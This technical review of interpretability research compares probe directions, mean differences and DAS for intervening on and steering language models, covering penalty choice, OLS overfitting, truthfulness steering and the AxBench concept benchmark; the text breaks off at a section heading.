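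The approximation holds only while the probe's scores are close to zero, so how strong the penalty has to be depends on the size of the activations. In the limit of a strong penalty, the score at a class mean is (n/8λ)‖μ₁ − μ₂‖². With 400 examples and λ = 10,000, this score is 0.125 if the class means are 5 apart. If they are 20 apart, it is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88, so the approximation fails. Doubling every activation has the same effect on the direction as dividing λ by four.

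Arora and colleagues suspected that the best λ depends on the number of entries, and this scaling may explain why. A squared distance is a sum over the entries, so it tends to be larger in models with more entries. The scaling also means that the same λ can be a strong penalty at one layer and a weak one at another if the layers' activations differ in size.

The limit explains where the direction ends up, but in all three models the best score comes from a penalty between the two extremes. An experiment on a larger model suggests why both extremes score worse.

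### Three directions for a birth year

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) varied the weight penalty on probes that predict a number instead of a class, in this case a person's year of birth. They used Llama-2-7B, which Meta released in 2023, and 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999. The prompts had the form "[name] was born in 19", so the next token should be the digit for the decade. The probe's input is the residual stream after layer 8 at the last token of the name, a vector with 4,096 entries. They chose this layer because swaps worked best there.

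They already knew that the model has a usable direction for such facts, because Heinzerling and Inui had found in 2024 that moving activations along one changes the model's answers. So if swapping along a probe's direction has no effect, the fault is probably in how the probe was fitted.

They compared three ways of finding a direction:

- Ordinary least squares (OLS) chooses the weights that minimise the squared error in predicting the year, with no penalty.
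- Ridge regression minimises the same error plus λ‖w‖². Emneby and colleagues fitted it with about a dozen values of λ and kept the one whose direction worked best in swaps.
- DAS learns a direction from the model's output after swaps, without fitting a prediction of the year.

They measured a swap's effect by the expected decade, which is the average of the digits 0 to 9, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If the model gives "2" and "4" a probability of 0.5 each, the expected decade is 3. The intervention loss is the average squared difference between the expected decade after the swap and the source person's birth decade. The prediction loss is the average squared error of a linear prediction of the birth year, with the years rescaled to a variance of one. For DAS, they fitted this linear prediction afterwards.

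| Direction | Prediction loss | Intervention loss | Variance of the activations along it | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

OLS predicts the year best on the data used to fit it, but swapping along its direction has practically no effect. The intervention loss is 13.7, the same as with unchanged activations. The ridge direction predicts the year less well but roughly halves the intervention loss.

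The ridge direction is also much closer to the DAS direction than the OLS direction is, at an angle of 26.3°. If two people's activations differed only along the DAS direction, a swap along the ridge direction would cover cos² 26.3°, or 80%, of the distance between them, and a swap along the OLS direction would cover less than 1%. This agreement between ridge regression and DAS is informative because the two methods have different weaknesses. DAS can exploit pathways that the model doesn't normally use, but ridge regression gains nothing from them during fitting, because the researchers use the model's behaviour only to choose among the dozen finished directions. As λ increases, the ridge direction turns steadily from the OLS direction towards the DAS direction, then turns away again once the penalty is too strong.

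Even the better directions give only partial control. The square root of 6.4 is about 2.5, so after a swap along the DAS direction the model's answer is still typically two or three decades from the source person's. Halving the loss also doesn't by itself show that the answer follows the source. If the model gave everyone's decade correctly and the pairs were random, leaving the activations alone would give a loss of twice the variance of the decades. An intervention that always produced the average decade would also halve that loss. So some of the improvement may come from removing the base person's decade rather than inserting the source's.

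Emneby and colleagues fitted and evaluated their directions on the full data, without holding out any people for testing. This could make DAS in particular look better than it is, because it had 4,096 numbers to adjust to the swaps. It is unlikely to explain why OLS failed.

### Why least squares favours directions that barely vary

The explanation is easiest to follow one direction at a time. Principal components are perpendicular directions, chosen so that the activations' coordinates along them are uncorrelated. The squared error then splits into a separate problem for each component. Let zⱼ be the coordinate of example j along a component, and fⱼ its birth year, both with their averages subtracted. The weight w for that component minimises

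Σⱼ (w zⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw²

Setting the derivative to zero gives w(Σⱼ zⱼ² + λ) = Σⱼ zⱼ fⱼ. Dividing by n turns the sums into a variance and a covariance:

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

Here cov is the covariance between the coordinate and the birth year, and σ² is the variance of the coordinate. OLS is the case λ = 0, where the weight is the covariance divided by the variance.

In any finite sample, a component unrelated to birth year still has a small covariance with it. If the year has a variance of one and the component has a standard deviation of σ, this covariance is typically about σ/√n. OLS divides it by σ², which leaves a weight of about 1/(σ√n), so irrelevant components get more weight when the activations vary less along them.

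The table shows this for n = 8,000 and three invented components. The first is irrelevant and hardly varies, and the second is related to the birth year. The third is irrelevant but varies as much as Llama-2's top principal component, which has a variance of 25,570. For the irrelevant components, the covariance is the size that chance typically produces.

| Component | σ | Covariance | Weight, no penalty | Weight, λ = 10⁴ | Weight, λ = 10⁸ |
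|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, hardly varies | 0.01 | 0.00011 | 1.1 | 0.00009 | 0.00000001 |
| Related to birth year | 2 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.00004 |
| Irrelevant, varies a lot | 160 | 1.8 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 | 0.00005 |
| Share of squared weight on the related component | | | 1% | over 99.9% | 42% |

With λ = 10⁴, λ/n is 1.25. Adding this to a variance of 4 leaves the related component with about three quarters of its weight. Adding it to a variance of 0.0001 makes the denominator about 12,500 times larger, so the irrelevant component's weight shrinks almost to zero. Without the penalty, a swap along the probe direction would move the activation only about 1% of the way along the related component.

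The last column suggests why too strong a penalty also does harm. When λ/n is much larger than all the variances, each weight is proportional to the covariance alone. Emneby and colleagues point out that a component unrelated to the target then gets no weight, however much it varies, but this holds only if its covariance is exactly zero. Chance produces larger covariances along components that vary more. In the example, the irrelevant component's chance covariance of 1.8 is larger than the related component's real one of 0.5. At λ = 10⁴ this does no harm, because the irrelevant component's large variance is also in the denominator of its weight.

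The results for Llama-2 fit this account. Emneby and colleagues used half of the prompts to find the principal components and the other half to measure their covariance with the birth year. This covariance was within three standard errors of zero for 3,976 of the 4,096 components. OLS puts most of its squared weight on components where a swap hardly changes the output, while the chosen ridge probe puts most of its own on components where a swap has a strong effect, and little on the top component.

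Directions that do nothing individually might still do something in combination. To test this, Emneby and colleagues took the 100 components with the largest OLS weights and used DAS to search all their combinations for a direction that changes the decade, but found none. These 100 components hold only 35% of the OLS probe's squared weight, so the search left out the components with smaller weights, which hold the other 65%.

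Overfitting also shows up in the predictions. When Emneby and colleagues fitted the probes on 80% of the people, the OLS loss was 0.05 on those people and 0.38 on the rest. Sampling noise alone would produce a gap of about this size. With 6,400 examples and 4,096 weights, standard theory predicts that the error on new data will be about (6,400/2,304)² ≈ 7.7 times the training error, and the observed ratio is 7.6. The chosen ridge probe hardly overfits, with losses of 0.27 and 0.28.

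The theory covers regression and not the logistic probes in CausalGym, as Emneby and colleagues acknowledge. But a similar formula holds for a penalised logistic probe with balanced classes, as long as its scores stay near zero. Replacing the logistic loss by its quadratic approximation gives each principal component a weight of about

w ≈ δ / (σ² + 4λ/n)

where δ is the difference between the class means along that component. For CausalGym's 400 examples and λ = 1,000, the added term is 10. Components with a variance far below 10 then get weights roughly in proportion to their class differences, and those with a much larger variance get less. When λ is large enough, the formula gives the mean difference again. The approximation breaks down for weak penalties on separable classes, where the scores grow large, but it offers a plausible answer to the question that Arora and colleagues left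 open. A moderate penalty keeps the probe from relying on components that barely vary, and still reduces the weight of those that vary a lot for other reasons.

### A transformer with no sampling noise

Emneby and colleagues' other experiment shows that chance covariances aren't the only problem, that more data doesn't always correct a probe's directions, and that testing the probe on new examples doesn't always reveal the error. They used a small transformer that Shai and colleagues had trained in 2024 on sequences from an artificial process. The process moves at random among three hidden states and produces one of three symbols at each step. The best possible prediction of the next symbol depends on the probabilities of the three hidden states, given the symbols so far. Shai and colleagues had found that a linear probe reads these probabilities from the activations almost perfectly, but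 they hadn't tested whether changing the activations along the probe's directions changes the output.

Emneby and colleagues fitted their probes to every possible sequence of one to eight symbols, weighted by how often the process produces it, so there was no sampling noise. Because the three probabilities sum to one, the probe's weights span a plane rather than a single direction. For each intervention, they chose a target set of probabilities and moved the activation along the plane so that the probe's reading changed by the right amount. They then compared the model's prediction for the next symbol with the exact correct one, over a grid of 496 targets and from three starting points.

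| Directions | Prediction loss | Intervention loss | Variance along them | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |

OLS predicts the hidden probabilities about 40 times more accurately than ridge regression, but its intervention loss is over 100 times larger. This is stronger evidence than the halved loss in Llama-2, because the ridge interventions produce nearly the right prediction for each target, which an intervention that always gave the same output could not do.

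The interventions along the OLS directions fail because they are far too small to affect the model's output. The activations' standard deviation along these directions is only about 0.0001, so OLS needs enormous weights to turn such small differences into probabilities. With weights that large, a tiny shift in the activation completely changes the probe's prediction but barely changes the network's output.

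A single component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ accounts for 91.5% of the OLS probe's squared weight. Emneby and colleagues don't claim to know why such components have any covariance with the target when nothing is sampled. The component's standard deviation, about 10⁻⁹, is small enough to be rounding error in the network's arithmetic, which can depend on the input in a repeatable way.

When Emneby and colleagues tested the probes on held-out sequences, OLS still predicted about ten times more accurately than the chosen ridge probe (a loss of 0.00043 against 0.0049), but interventions along the OLS directions still had no effect. For Llama-2, the ridge probe had been better than OLS both at predicting held-out data and for intervening. Held-out accuracy is therefore an unreliable guide to λ when the aim is to intervene.

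Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing λ by the effect of interventions instead. This makes the probe direction less independent of the model's behaviour, so a successful swap along it is less convincing. The problem matters little if the researcher picks from a dozen candidates, since every candidate still comes from fitting the labels. The recommendation is based on one language model, one attribute and one toy transformer. The theory shows only that OLS is prone to one kind of failure, and doesn't guarantee that a penalised probe finds a direction the model uses.

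### Choosing the penalty by accuracy

*RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) fits a logistic probe with an L2 penalty to find directions for steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. For each layer, it tries several values of λ, keeps the one with the highest accuracy on a validation set, and refits the probe with that λ on the training and validation data together.

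Gao and colleagues tested RAPTOR on seven chat models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and six datasets, on topics such as sarcasm, hate speech and facts about cities. With the best layer chosen each time, it averaged 87.4% accuracy, compared with 87.1% and 85.4% for two methods that are more complicated, and it trained faster than either. The directions were fairly stable. The researchers refitted the probes 20 times, each time dropping a random fifth of the data, and the average cosine similarity between the resulting directions was between 0.87 and 0.98, depending on the model and dataset. But any two of those runs shared about 80% of their examples, so directions from probes trained on separate data would probably be less similar.

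A direction can be stable even if the model doesn't use it. The OLS probe for the toy transformer was fitted to every possible sequence, so refitting it on the same data would give the same direction each time, yet that direction has no effect. Gao and colleagues' theoretical analysis assumes that some true direction generates the labels and shows how λ affects the probe's alignment with it, but it doesn't show that the later layers read that direction.

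Gao and colleagues' steering experiments don't settle the matter. They calculate how far to move each activation so that the probe's probability reaches 0.9999, or 0.0001 when steering away from a concept. The distance is (g₀ − g)/‖ω‖, where g is the probe's current score, g₀ the target score and ω the probe's weight vector. They count a success when the probability reaches the target, and report 100% success for every dataset and direction. The formula nearly guarantees this result. The OLS probe in the toy transformer would do equally well on this test, because its reading also changes exactly as intended. Gao and colleagues add some examples of steered text, but their success rate doesn't depend on what the model writes.

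RAPTOR also standardises every entry of the activation before fitting. With a very strong penalty, the weight on each standardised entry is proportional to the entry's mean difference between the classes divided by its standard deviation. Converting the weights back to the original activations divides by the standard deviation again. The limit is therefore the mean difference with each entry divided by its variance, instead of the mean difference itself. An entry with a standard deviation of 0.1 gets 100 times the weight of one with a standard deviation of 1 and the same mean difference. Standardising can therefore bring back some of the extra weight on entries that barely vary, even when the penalty is strong.

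RAPTOR's directions may still be good for steering, since its penalty may remove the worst of the problem whichever criterion is used to choose its strength. Neither study compares the two criteria on the same probes. Emneby and colleagues suggest choosing λ for logistic probes by intervention as a next step. Arora and colleagues had already done this on a small scale in their search on the three smallest Pythia models. The choice of criterion matters most for features that are easy to read, such as gender in Pythia-70m. When several values of λ all reach 100% validation accuracy, accuracy can't be used to choose between them, although their directions may differ greatly in how much they change the model's output.

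## True and false statements: the probe's direction against the mean difference

A swap takes its replacement value from a source sentence. Someone who wants a model to answer more truthfully usually has no such sentence, because a sentence containing the right answer would make the intervention unnecessary. Researchers therefore often steer the model instead, adding the same vector to its activations for every input. Several studies of truth have compared the probe direction and the mean difference as choices for that vector.

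### Steering by addition

Steering replaces an activation h with

h + αw

where w is a direction of length one and α sets the length and sign of the push. In the earlier two-dimensional example of a swap, the base activation lay at 3.0 along the direction and the source at 0.4, so the swap moved the base by −2.6. Steering with α = −2.6 would move that activation to the same place. But it would also move an activation that already lay at 0.4, taking it to −2.2, and perhaps no real sentence produces a value like that.

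Suppose again that the log odds of the desired answer change linearly with the activation, with gradient g. Swapping between two activations that differ by Δ changes the log odds by (Δ·w)(g·w), and steering changes them by α(g·w). Reversing w therefore reverses the effect of steering but doesn't change the effect of a swap. A swap also fails if the two activations hardly differ along w, as happened with the least-squares directions in the toy transformer. Steering needs only a direction that the later layers respond to, because the researcher chooses the size of the change, α.

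The freedom to choose α makes directions harder to compare. A long enough push along almost any direction will change what a model writes, and may also ruin the text. Whether one direction steers better than another can depend on how a study sets α for each.

### Inference-time intervention

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, made an early attempt to steer a model toward true answers. They used Meta's LLaMA-7B and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that some people get wrong because of common misconceptions. A probe on the model's activations could tell true answers from false ones with an accuracy 40 percentage points higher than the accuracy of the model's own answers, and they wanted to close this gap.

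They intervened on attention heads. Each transformer layer contains several of these units, which fetch information from other tokens and add their results to the residual stream. Li and colleagues joined each question with each of its true and false reference answers, which gave 5,918 labelled texts, and fitted a separate probe to every head's activation at the last token. For many heads the probe did no better than chance (50%), while for the best one it reached 83.3% on validation data. They kept the K heads with the most accurate probes and added

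ασθ

to the activations of these heads at every token the model wrote. Here θ is the direction for that head, and σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it. They found K and α by trying a range of values.

They report that this raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. Two fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 graded the answers, and a check by human graders suggested that the models slightly overestimate truthfulness. A model could be perfectly truthful by always replying "I have no comment", so the main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. Stronger steering made the answers more truthful but less helpful, so Li and colleagues leave the choice of α to the user.

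For θ, they compared the probe's weights with the mean difference between true and false answers, and with a direction from a method that uses no labels. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, cite this comparison as evidence that the mean difference can steer better than a trained probe. Such comparisons are complicated by the factor σ, which scales the length of the push. Training a probe tends to produce a direction along which activations vary little within a class, so its σ is smaller and the same α gives a shorter push. A fair comparison therefore requires a separate search for the best α for each direction.

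### Cities, numbers and Spanish words

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave a reason to expect the mean difference to do better than the probe's direction. They studied LLaMA-2 with simpler material than TruthfulQA, using short statements that are plainly true or false, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" or "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four".

Marks and Tegmark first looked for the activations that affect the model's answer. They gave the model a prompt with two statements labeled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a third for it to label, "The city of Chicago is in Canada". They then replaced one activation at a time with the activation from the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, which makes the statement true. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the answer moved toward TRUE when the replaced activation was at the city's name, at the last word or full stop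 of the statement, or at the end of the whole prompt. They trained their probes on activations from the end of the statement, where an activation can hold information about all of it. Marks and Tegmark therefore chose where to intervene by the effect on the model's output, whereas Li and colleagues chose by probe accuracy.

The argument against logistic regression starts from a case where the model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not at right angles to it. Variation in the unrelated feature then makes true and false statements harder to separate along the truth direction. Logistic regression can separate them better by tilting its weights until the unrelated feature no longer affects the score, but this moves the weights away from the truth direction. The mean difference avoids this problem if the unrelated feature is equally common among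 true and false statements, because its contribution cancels when one average is subtracted from the other, leaving only the truth direction.

Marks and Tegmark report that the mean difference was about as accurate as logistic regression at classifying statements, including kinds that were not in the training data. It also had more influence on the model's output. By changing activations along these directions, they got LLaMA-2 to treat false statements as true and true ones as false.

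This reverses the ranking in CausalGym, where the probe had the larger effect in all nine Pythia models. The penalty on the weights may explain part of the disagreement. Marks and Tegmark's argument assumes a probe with little or no penalty, and unpenalised probes also lost to or tied with the mean difference in the three smallest Pythia models.

The mean difference also has a weakness, because it includes every feature that correlates with truth in the training data. For example, true statements about cities pair names that often occur together. Across statements about cities, the correlation between truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text is 0.85. For the negated versions, such as "The city of Paris is not in Japan", it is −0.63.

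Marks and Tegmark therefore also trained on the plain and negated statements together. Let t be the direction for truth and c the direction for a close association between the two names, and suppose both features take the values 1 and −1. Among the plain statements, the true ones have a close association and the false ones don't, so the mean difference is 2t + 2c. Among the negated statements this is reversed, so the mean difference is 2t − 2c. If the training data contain equal numbers of both, the mean difference is 2t. The mixture also helps a probe, because association no longer predicts the label.

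### Why a good reader's weights point elsewhere

Neuroscientists had a similar problem with linear classifiers trained to decode what people were seeing or doing from brain recordings. Haufe and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that the weights of such a classifier don't show where the signal is. A sensor that picks up no signal can get a large weight if it helps cancel noise in another sensor. Sadeghi and Becker apply this result to language models.

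Here is an activation with two entries where this happens:

h₁ = s + n₁ + n₂
h₂ = n₂

Let s be 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, and let n₁ and n₂ be independent noise with a variance of 1. The second entry does not depend on s, so the mean difference is (1, 0). Within each class, the entries have variances of 2 and 1 and a covariance of 1, so the covariance matrix is Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]].

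The second entry is still useful for reading truth, because subtracting it from the first removes the noise they share, leaving h₁ − h₂ = s + n₁. The weights for this subtraction, (1, −1), are those of the linear discriminant from the comparison of methods on the grammar tasks. With these weights, the class averages differ by 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, so the classes are 1.0 standard deviations apart. Along the mean difference, the averages also differ by 1, but the noise has a standard deviation of 1.41, so the classes are only 0.71 standard deviations apart. The direction that better separates true from false statements is therefore 45° away from the mean difference.

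Haufe and colleagues also showed that multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of all the activations recovers the pattern that the signal makes. With equally many true and false statements, that matrix is [[2.25, 1], [1, 1]]. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1.25, 0), which points along the mean difference.

Adding (1, 0) to the activation of a false statement makes it statistically indistinguishable from the activation of a true one. Adding (1, −1) raises the first entry by the same amount but also lowers the second, which is unrelated to truth. If n₂ reflects the statement's topic, for example, adding (1, −1) also changes the model's representation of the topic.

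The algebra explains why the directions differ, but it doesn't prove that the mean difference steers better. That depends on what the later layers compute, and cancelling the noise would be useful there too. If they compute h₁ − h₂, a push of length one along (1, −1) changes the result by 1.41, while a push of length one along the mean difference changes it by only 1.

### Between the discriminant and the mean difference

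Sadeghi and Becker tested a whole range of directions between the two. For each value of λ, they took the vector

(Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

and scaled it to length one. Δμ is the mean difference, and I is the identity matrix, so λ adds the same amount to the variance of every entry. They measured λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per entry. In the example above, τ is 1.5, and the formula gives these directions:

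| λ | Direction before scaling | Angle to the mean difference | Separation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −1) | 45° | 1.00 |
| τ | (2.5, −1) | 21.8° | 0.86 |
| 10τ | (16, −1) | 3.6° | 0.73 |
| very large | (1, 0) | 0° | 0.71 |

An L2 penalty turns the direction of a logistic probe in much the same way, according to the approximate formula in the discussion of birth years. But Sadeghi and Becker calculated their directions in closed form rather than training probes, so their results may not hold for trained probes.

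They tested the directions in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, mostly at one layer a little before the middle of each model. They used TruthfulQA for truthfulness and 2,000 Yelp reviews for sentiment. They measured how well a direction reads a feature by AUROC, the probability that a random true answer gets a higher score than a random false one. For truthfulness, they measured steering by the change in how much more likely the true answer was than the best false one under the model. For sentiment, they used the change in the log odds of positive against negative words after "Overall, the experience was".

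Sadeghi and Becker applied each push to 200 neutral sentences and measured how much it changed the model's next-token probabilities, using the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities. They then compared the directions at strengths that made this change equal, so that no direction would look better merely because it disturbed the model more.

At the main layer, reading was best at λ between τ and 3τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean difference reached only 0.60 to 0.89. Steering was best at larger λ, between 10τ and 316τ. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten layers in each of three models, for two concepts, which gave 60 combinations. In 59 of them, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best reading directions were. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of Llama, where steering along the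 mean difference moved the answers slightly the wrong way. The 60 combinations are not independent, since they share models and concepts.

Most of the gap between the effects of the probe's direction and the mean difference can be explained by assuming that only the part of a push along the mean difference affects the answer. At λ = τ, the probe directions have a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference. The limit on side effects allows pushes along them to be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as pushes along the mean difference, which is too little to make up for the low cosine. For truthfulness in Llama, this assumption predicts 38% of the mean difference's effect, and the measured effect was 21%.

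The best point for steering was less stable. The table gives steering effects as a percentage of the mean difference's effect. The "best" direction is the one with the largest effect on half of the held-out data, and the table shows its effect on the other half. The first number in each cell comes from the main experiment, and the second from a repetition in which Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts to find the directions and to steer.

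| Concept | Model | λ = τ (main / matched) | Best λ (main / matched) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 21 / 29 | 101 / 104 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 25 / 19 | 110 / 108 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 64 / 130 | 107 / 187 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 76 / 22 | 131 / 103 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 79 / 34 | 156 / 131 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 100 / 54 | 127 / 99 |

In the main sentiment experiment, an intermediate direction beat the mean difference by 27% to 56%. But those directions came from the first 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts were the first 24 words followed by "Overall, the experience was". When Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from the steering prompts, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The original mean difference had probably included differences between long reviews that don't matter at the end of a short prompt. An intermediate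 direction gives less weight to entries that vary a lot within a class, which may have removed some of those differences.

The matched texts had the opposite effect on truthfulness in Gemma, where the intermediate direction's advantage rose from 7% to 87%, mainly because the mean difference lost two thirds of its effect once the prompt no longer contained an instruction to answer literally and carefully. The advantage also depended on the operation. When Sadeghi and Becker rotated activations toward the direction instead of adding it, an intermediate direction beat the mean difference on truthfulness by 73% in Llama and 40% in Qwen. However, their rotation also let these directions push harder on the test questions than on the neutral sentences.

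In CausalGym, too, the probes with the largest effect had a moderate penalty, which put them between an unpenalized probe and the mean difference. Both studies show that the most accurate probe needs testing before anyone uses it to change a model, but neither shows that the mean difference is always the best choice.

### Does the angle mean anything?

Park and colleagues, who described the linear representation hypothesis, argue on theoretical grounds that the ordinary angle between a reading direction and a steering direction is the wrong way to compare them.

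The angle between a probe's weights and a steering vector depends on the units of the activations. Suppose both vectors are (1, 1), so the angle between them is zero. If we multiply the first entry of every activation by 10 and adjust the next layer's weights to compensate, the network computes exactly what it did before. But the steering vector must become (10, 1) to have the same effect, and the probe's weights must become (0.1, 1) to give the same scores. The angle between them is now 79°.

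An inner product is a rule for measuring lengths and angles. The ordinary one multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results, and any suitable matrix M defines another, u·Mv. Each steering vector v then has a matching probe with weights Mv. In the example with two noise terms, setting M to Σ⁻¹ turns the mean difference (1, 0) into (1, −1), the weights of the discriminant. These two vectors are 45° apart under the ordinary inner product, but they represent the same direction, the first as a steering vector and the second as probe weights.

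Park and colleagues choose M so that concepts are at right angles if they can vary independently, such as whether a word is English or French and whether it refers to a man or a woman. They call the result the causal inner product. Their theory covers the last activation, from which the model computes next-token probabilities. They estimate M from the vectors it uses to score each possible token. Under this inner product, the same direction can be used to measure a concept and to change it.

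If they are right, a large angle between a probe's direction and the mean difference doesn't show that either corresponds to the wrong feature. But this doesn't justify adding the probe's weights directly to the activations, because both the theory and the result of Haufe and colleagues require converting the weights first.

Sadeghi and Becker used the same distinction to transfer directions between models. They fitted linear maps between the activations of each pair of models on neutral text. To transfer a steering vector, they applied the map from the original model to the new one. To transfer a probe's weights, they applied the transpose of the map from the new model to the original. After the transfer, probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance part of their AUROC, and mean differences kept 44% to 93% of their steering effect. These percentages measure different things, so the comparison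 is rough, and the maps may account for some of the loss.

The conversion is less reliable when the probe is fit to a finite sample. For a least-squares probe, multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the training activations gives exactly the covariance of each entry with the label. Ridge regression approaches this same direction as its penalty grows, and for birth years in Llama-2 it was not the best direction. The conversion leaves unchanged any chance covariance between the label and entries that vary a lot.

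### Steering toward correct answers

Steering toward truth would be more useful if it also worked for reasoning, where models often make mistakes that aren't popular misconceptions. Three studies from 2026 tried to steer models toward correct answers, and only one found an effect.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, fitted logistic probes to TruthfulQA in eleven models, with an L2 penalty ten times as strong as scikit-learn's default. In Qwen2-7B, the probe separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.94. They scaled the probe's weights to length one, multiplied them by a factor α between −5 and 5, and added the result at every token. On 617 held-out questions, the error rate was 56% without steering, 61% at α = −5 and 52% at α = 5. Steering along a random direction or one at right angles to the probe changed the error rate by less than one point.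 Across six models, including Qwen2-7B, the error rates at the two ends of the α range differed by 2.8 to 10.0 points.

The controls make it likely that the probe direction itself caused the change. But the improvement over the unsteered Qwen model is small, about 25 questions, because more than half of the difference between the two ends comes from making the model worse. Cho and colleagues say that all their results concern given answers and leave free-form writing to future work, so the error rates may not hold for text the steered model writes by itself.

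Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, found no such effect. They trained a transformer with 3 million parameters on an arithmetic game in which the player combines six numbers to reach a target. With 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, multiplying 10 by 50 is a good start, because subtracting 75 then gives the answer. Multiplying 6 by 75 leads to a dead end, and the model has to go back. The model's small size let them test many tokens, layers and attention heads.

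As the model worked through a problem, probes predicted with increasing accuracy whether it would succeed, reaching an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end. Nwadike and colleagues then steered along probe directions, mean differences, and vectors optimised directly to make correct final answers more likely. In their main test on attention heads, no setting corrected more than 5 of 256 answers. One mean-difference setting corrected 5 and made 4 correct answers wrong, while the probe direction, applied to all 22 heads, corrected 3 and made 7 wrong. A net gain of four percentage points, the size of the improvement in Qwen, would have meant about 10 more correct answers, so this test could probably have detected it. Steering did change how long the model worked and how often it backtracked, so it was strong enough to affect the model's behaviour.

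*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) also reports a failure to steer. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its layers four times for every token. A probe used the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on logic puzzles to predict whether its answer would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.758. Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction, including probe weights and the mean difference, and none changed the success rate consistently. One steering module, trained by reinforcement learning, received more reward during training but did no better than a random direction on 12 new tasks. The tests were small, so Kirin's result is much weaker evidence than the arithmetic study.

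The choice between the probe's direction and the mean difference can't explain these outcomes. Cho and colleagues succeeded with plain probe weights, and in the arithmetic game even vectors trained on correct answers failed.

A more likely explanation is that steering adds the same vector to every problem. Many TruthfulQA questions contrast a popular misconception with a more cautious answer, so a general shift toward caution could improve many answers at once. In the arithmetic game, the right move depends on the numbers, so a fixed vector can't specify it. The vector could help only by changing a general habit, such as how readily the model abandons an approach. Nwadike and colleagues cite studies in which steering such habits, including reflection and switching between approaches, improved accuracy.

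The correctness signal may also be a consequence of how the problem is going. An activation may indicate that the target is still within reach because the remaining numbers allow it, and changing the activation doesn't change the numbers. Kirin compares the signal to a fuel gauge. In Kirin's second set of puzzles, simple facts about the question and the model's confidence in its own words predicted success about as well as the probe did, so the probe is probably detecting difficulty in part, and pushing an activation toward "easy" doesn't make a puzzle easier.

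Two further results fit this explanation. Cho and colleagues found that probes trained only on TruthfulQA did little better than chance on other question sets, with average AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66. The direction they steered along may therefore have more to do with misconceptions than with correctness in general. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models toward "unknown", along the mean difference between factual questions the model could not answer correctly in six attempts and questions it could. Steering made the models decline to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often on questions where they had been wrong and inconsistent. But where a model had been wrong although one of its other attempts was right, steering produced the correct answer in only 3% to 11% of cases, about as often as steering along a random direction. This does not directly test steering toward correctness, since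 they steered toward abstention, but it shows that steering along a fixed direction can make a model more cautious without making it more accurate.

The explanation remains uncertain because the three studies also differ in model size, type of training, and whether the steered model had to write out its own solution. None of them steered the same model with the same method on both misconceptions and multi-step problems, which would be the most direct way to test whether the task makes the difference.

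## Five hundred concepts in Gemma: detection and steering measured side by side

The steering studies described so far each covered only a few concepts. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared more than a dozen methods on 500 concepts at each of four layers. It tested most of them both at detecting a concept in text and at making a model write about it. On CausalGym's grammar tasks, the probe had a larger effect than the mean difference. In AxBench, the two detect concepts equally well, but the probe scores less than half as high as the mean difference at steering.

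### Concepts and training texts

The models are the 2- and 9-billion-parameter instruction-following versions of Google's Gemma-2. Wu and colleagues used the residual stream after layers 10 and 20 of the smaller model and layers 20 and 31 of the larger one. They took their concepts from a public list describing what each direction in a set of sparse autoencoders seems to represent. Language models wrote most of these descriptions, which range from C++ syntax to "Statements about the nature and condition of entities".

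One concept on the list is "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". For each such concept, the training data consist of 144 texts:

- For the 72 positive texts, GPT-4o-mini, a model from OpenAI, answered ordinary instructions while working the concept into its answers. Asked why some people choose private schools, for example, it might dwell on happy mornings in the school garden.
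- For the 72 negative texts, Gemma answered instructions without being told about any concept.

The test set has about 72 more texts per concept, including some hard negatives. For each hard negative, GPT-4o-mini wrote an answer that uses a word related to the concept, but in an unrelated sense. For positive sentiment, the word could be "bright" in a sentence about lamps.

Different models wrote the positive and negative training texts, so a direction fitted to them may partly separate two writing styles. Style would not help distinguish the positive texts from the hard negatives, because the same model wrote both. Vocabulary is more useful. A logistic regression on word counts, without Gemma's activations, detects the concepts with an average AUROC of 0.914.

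### A different kind of probe

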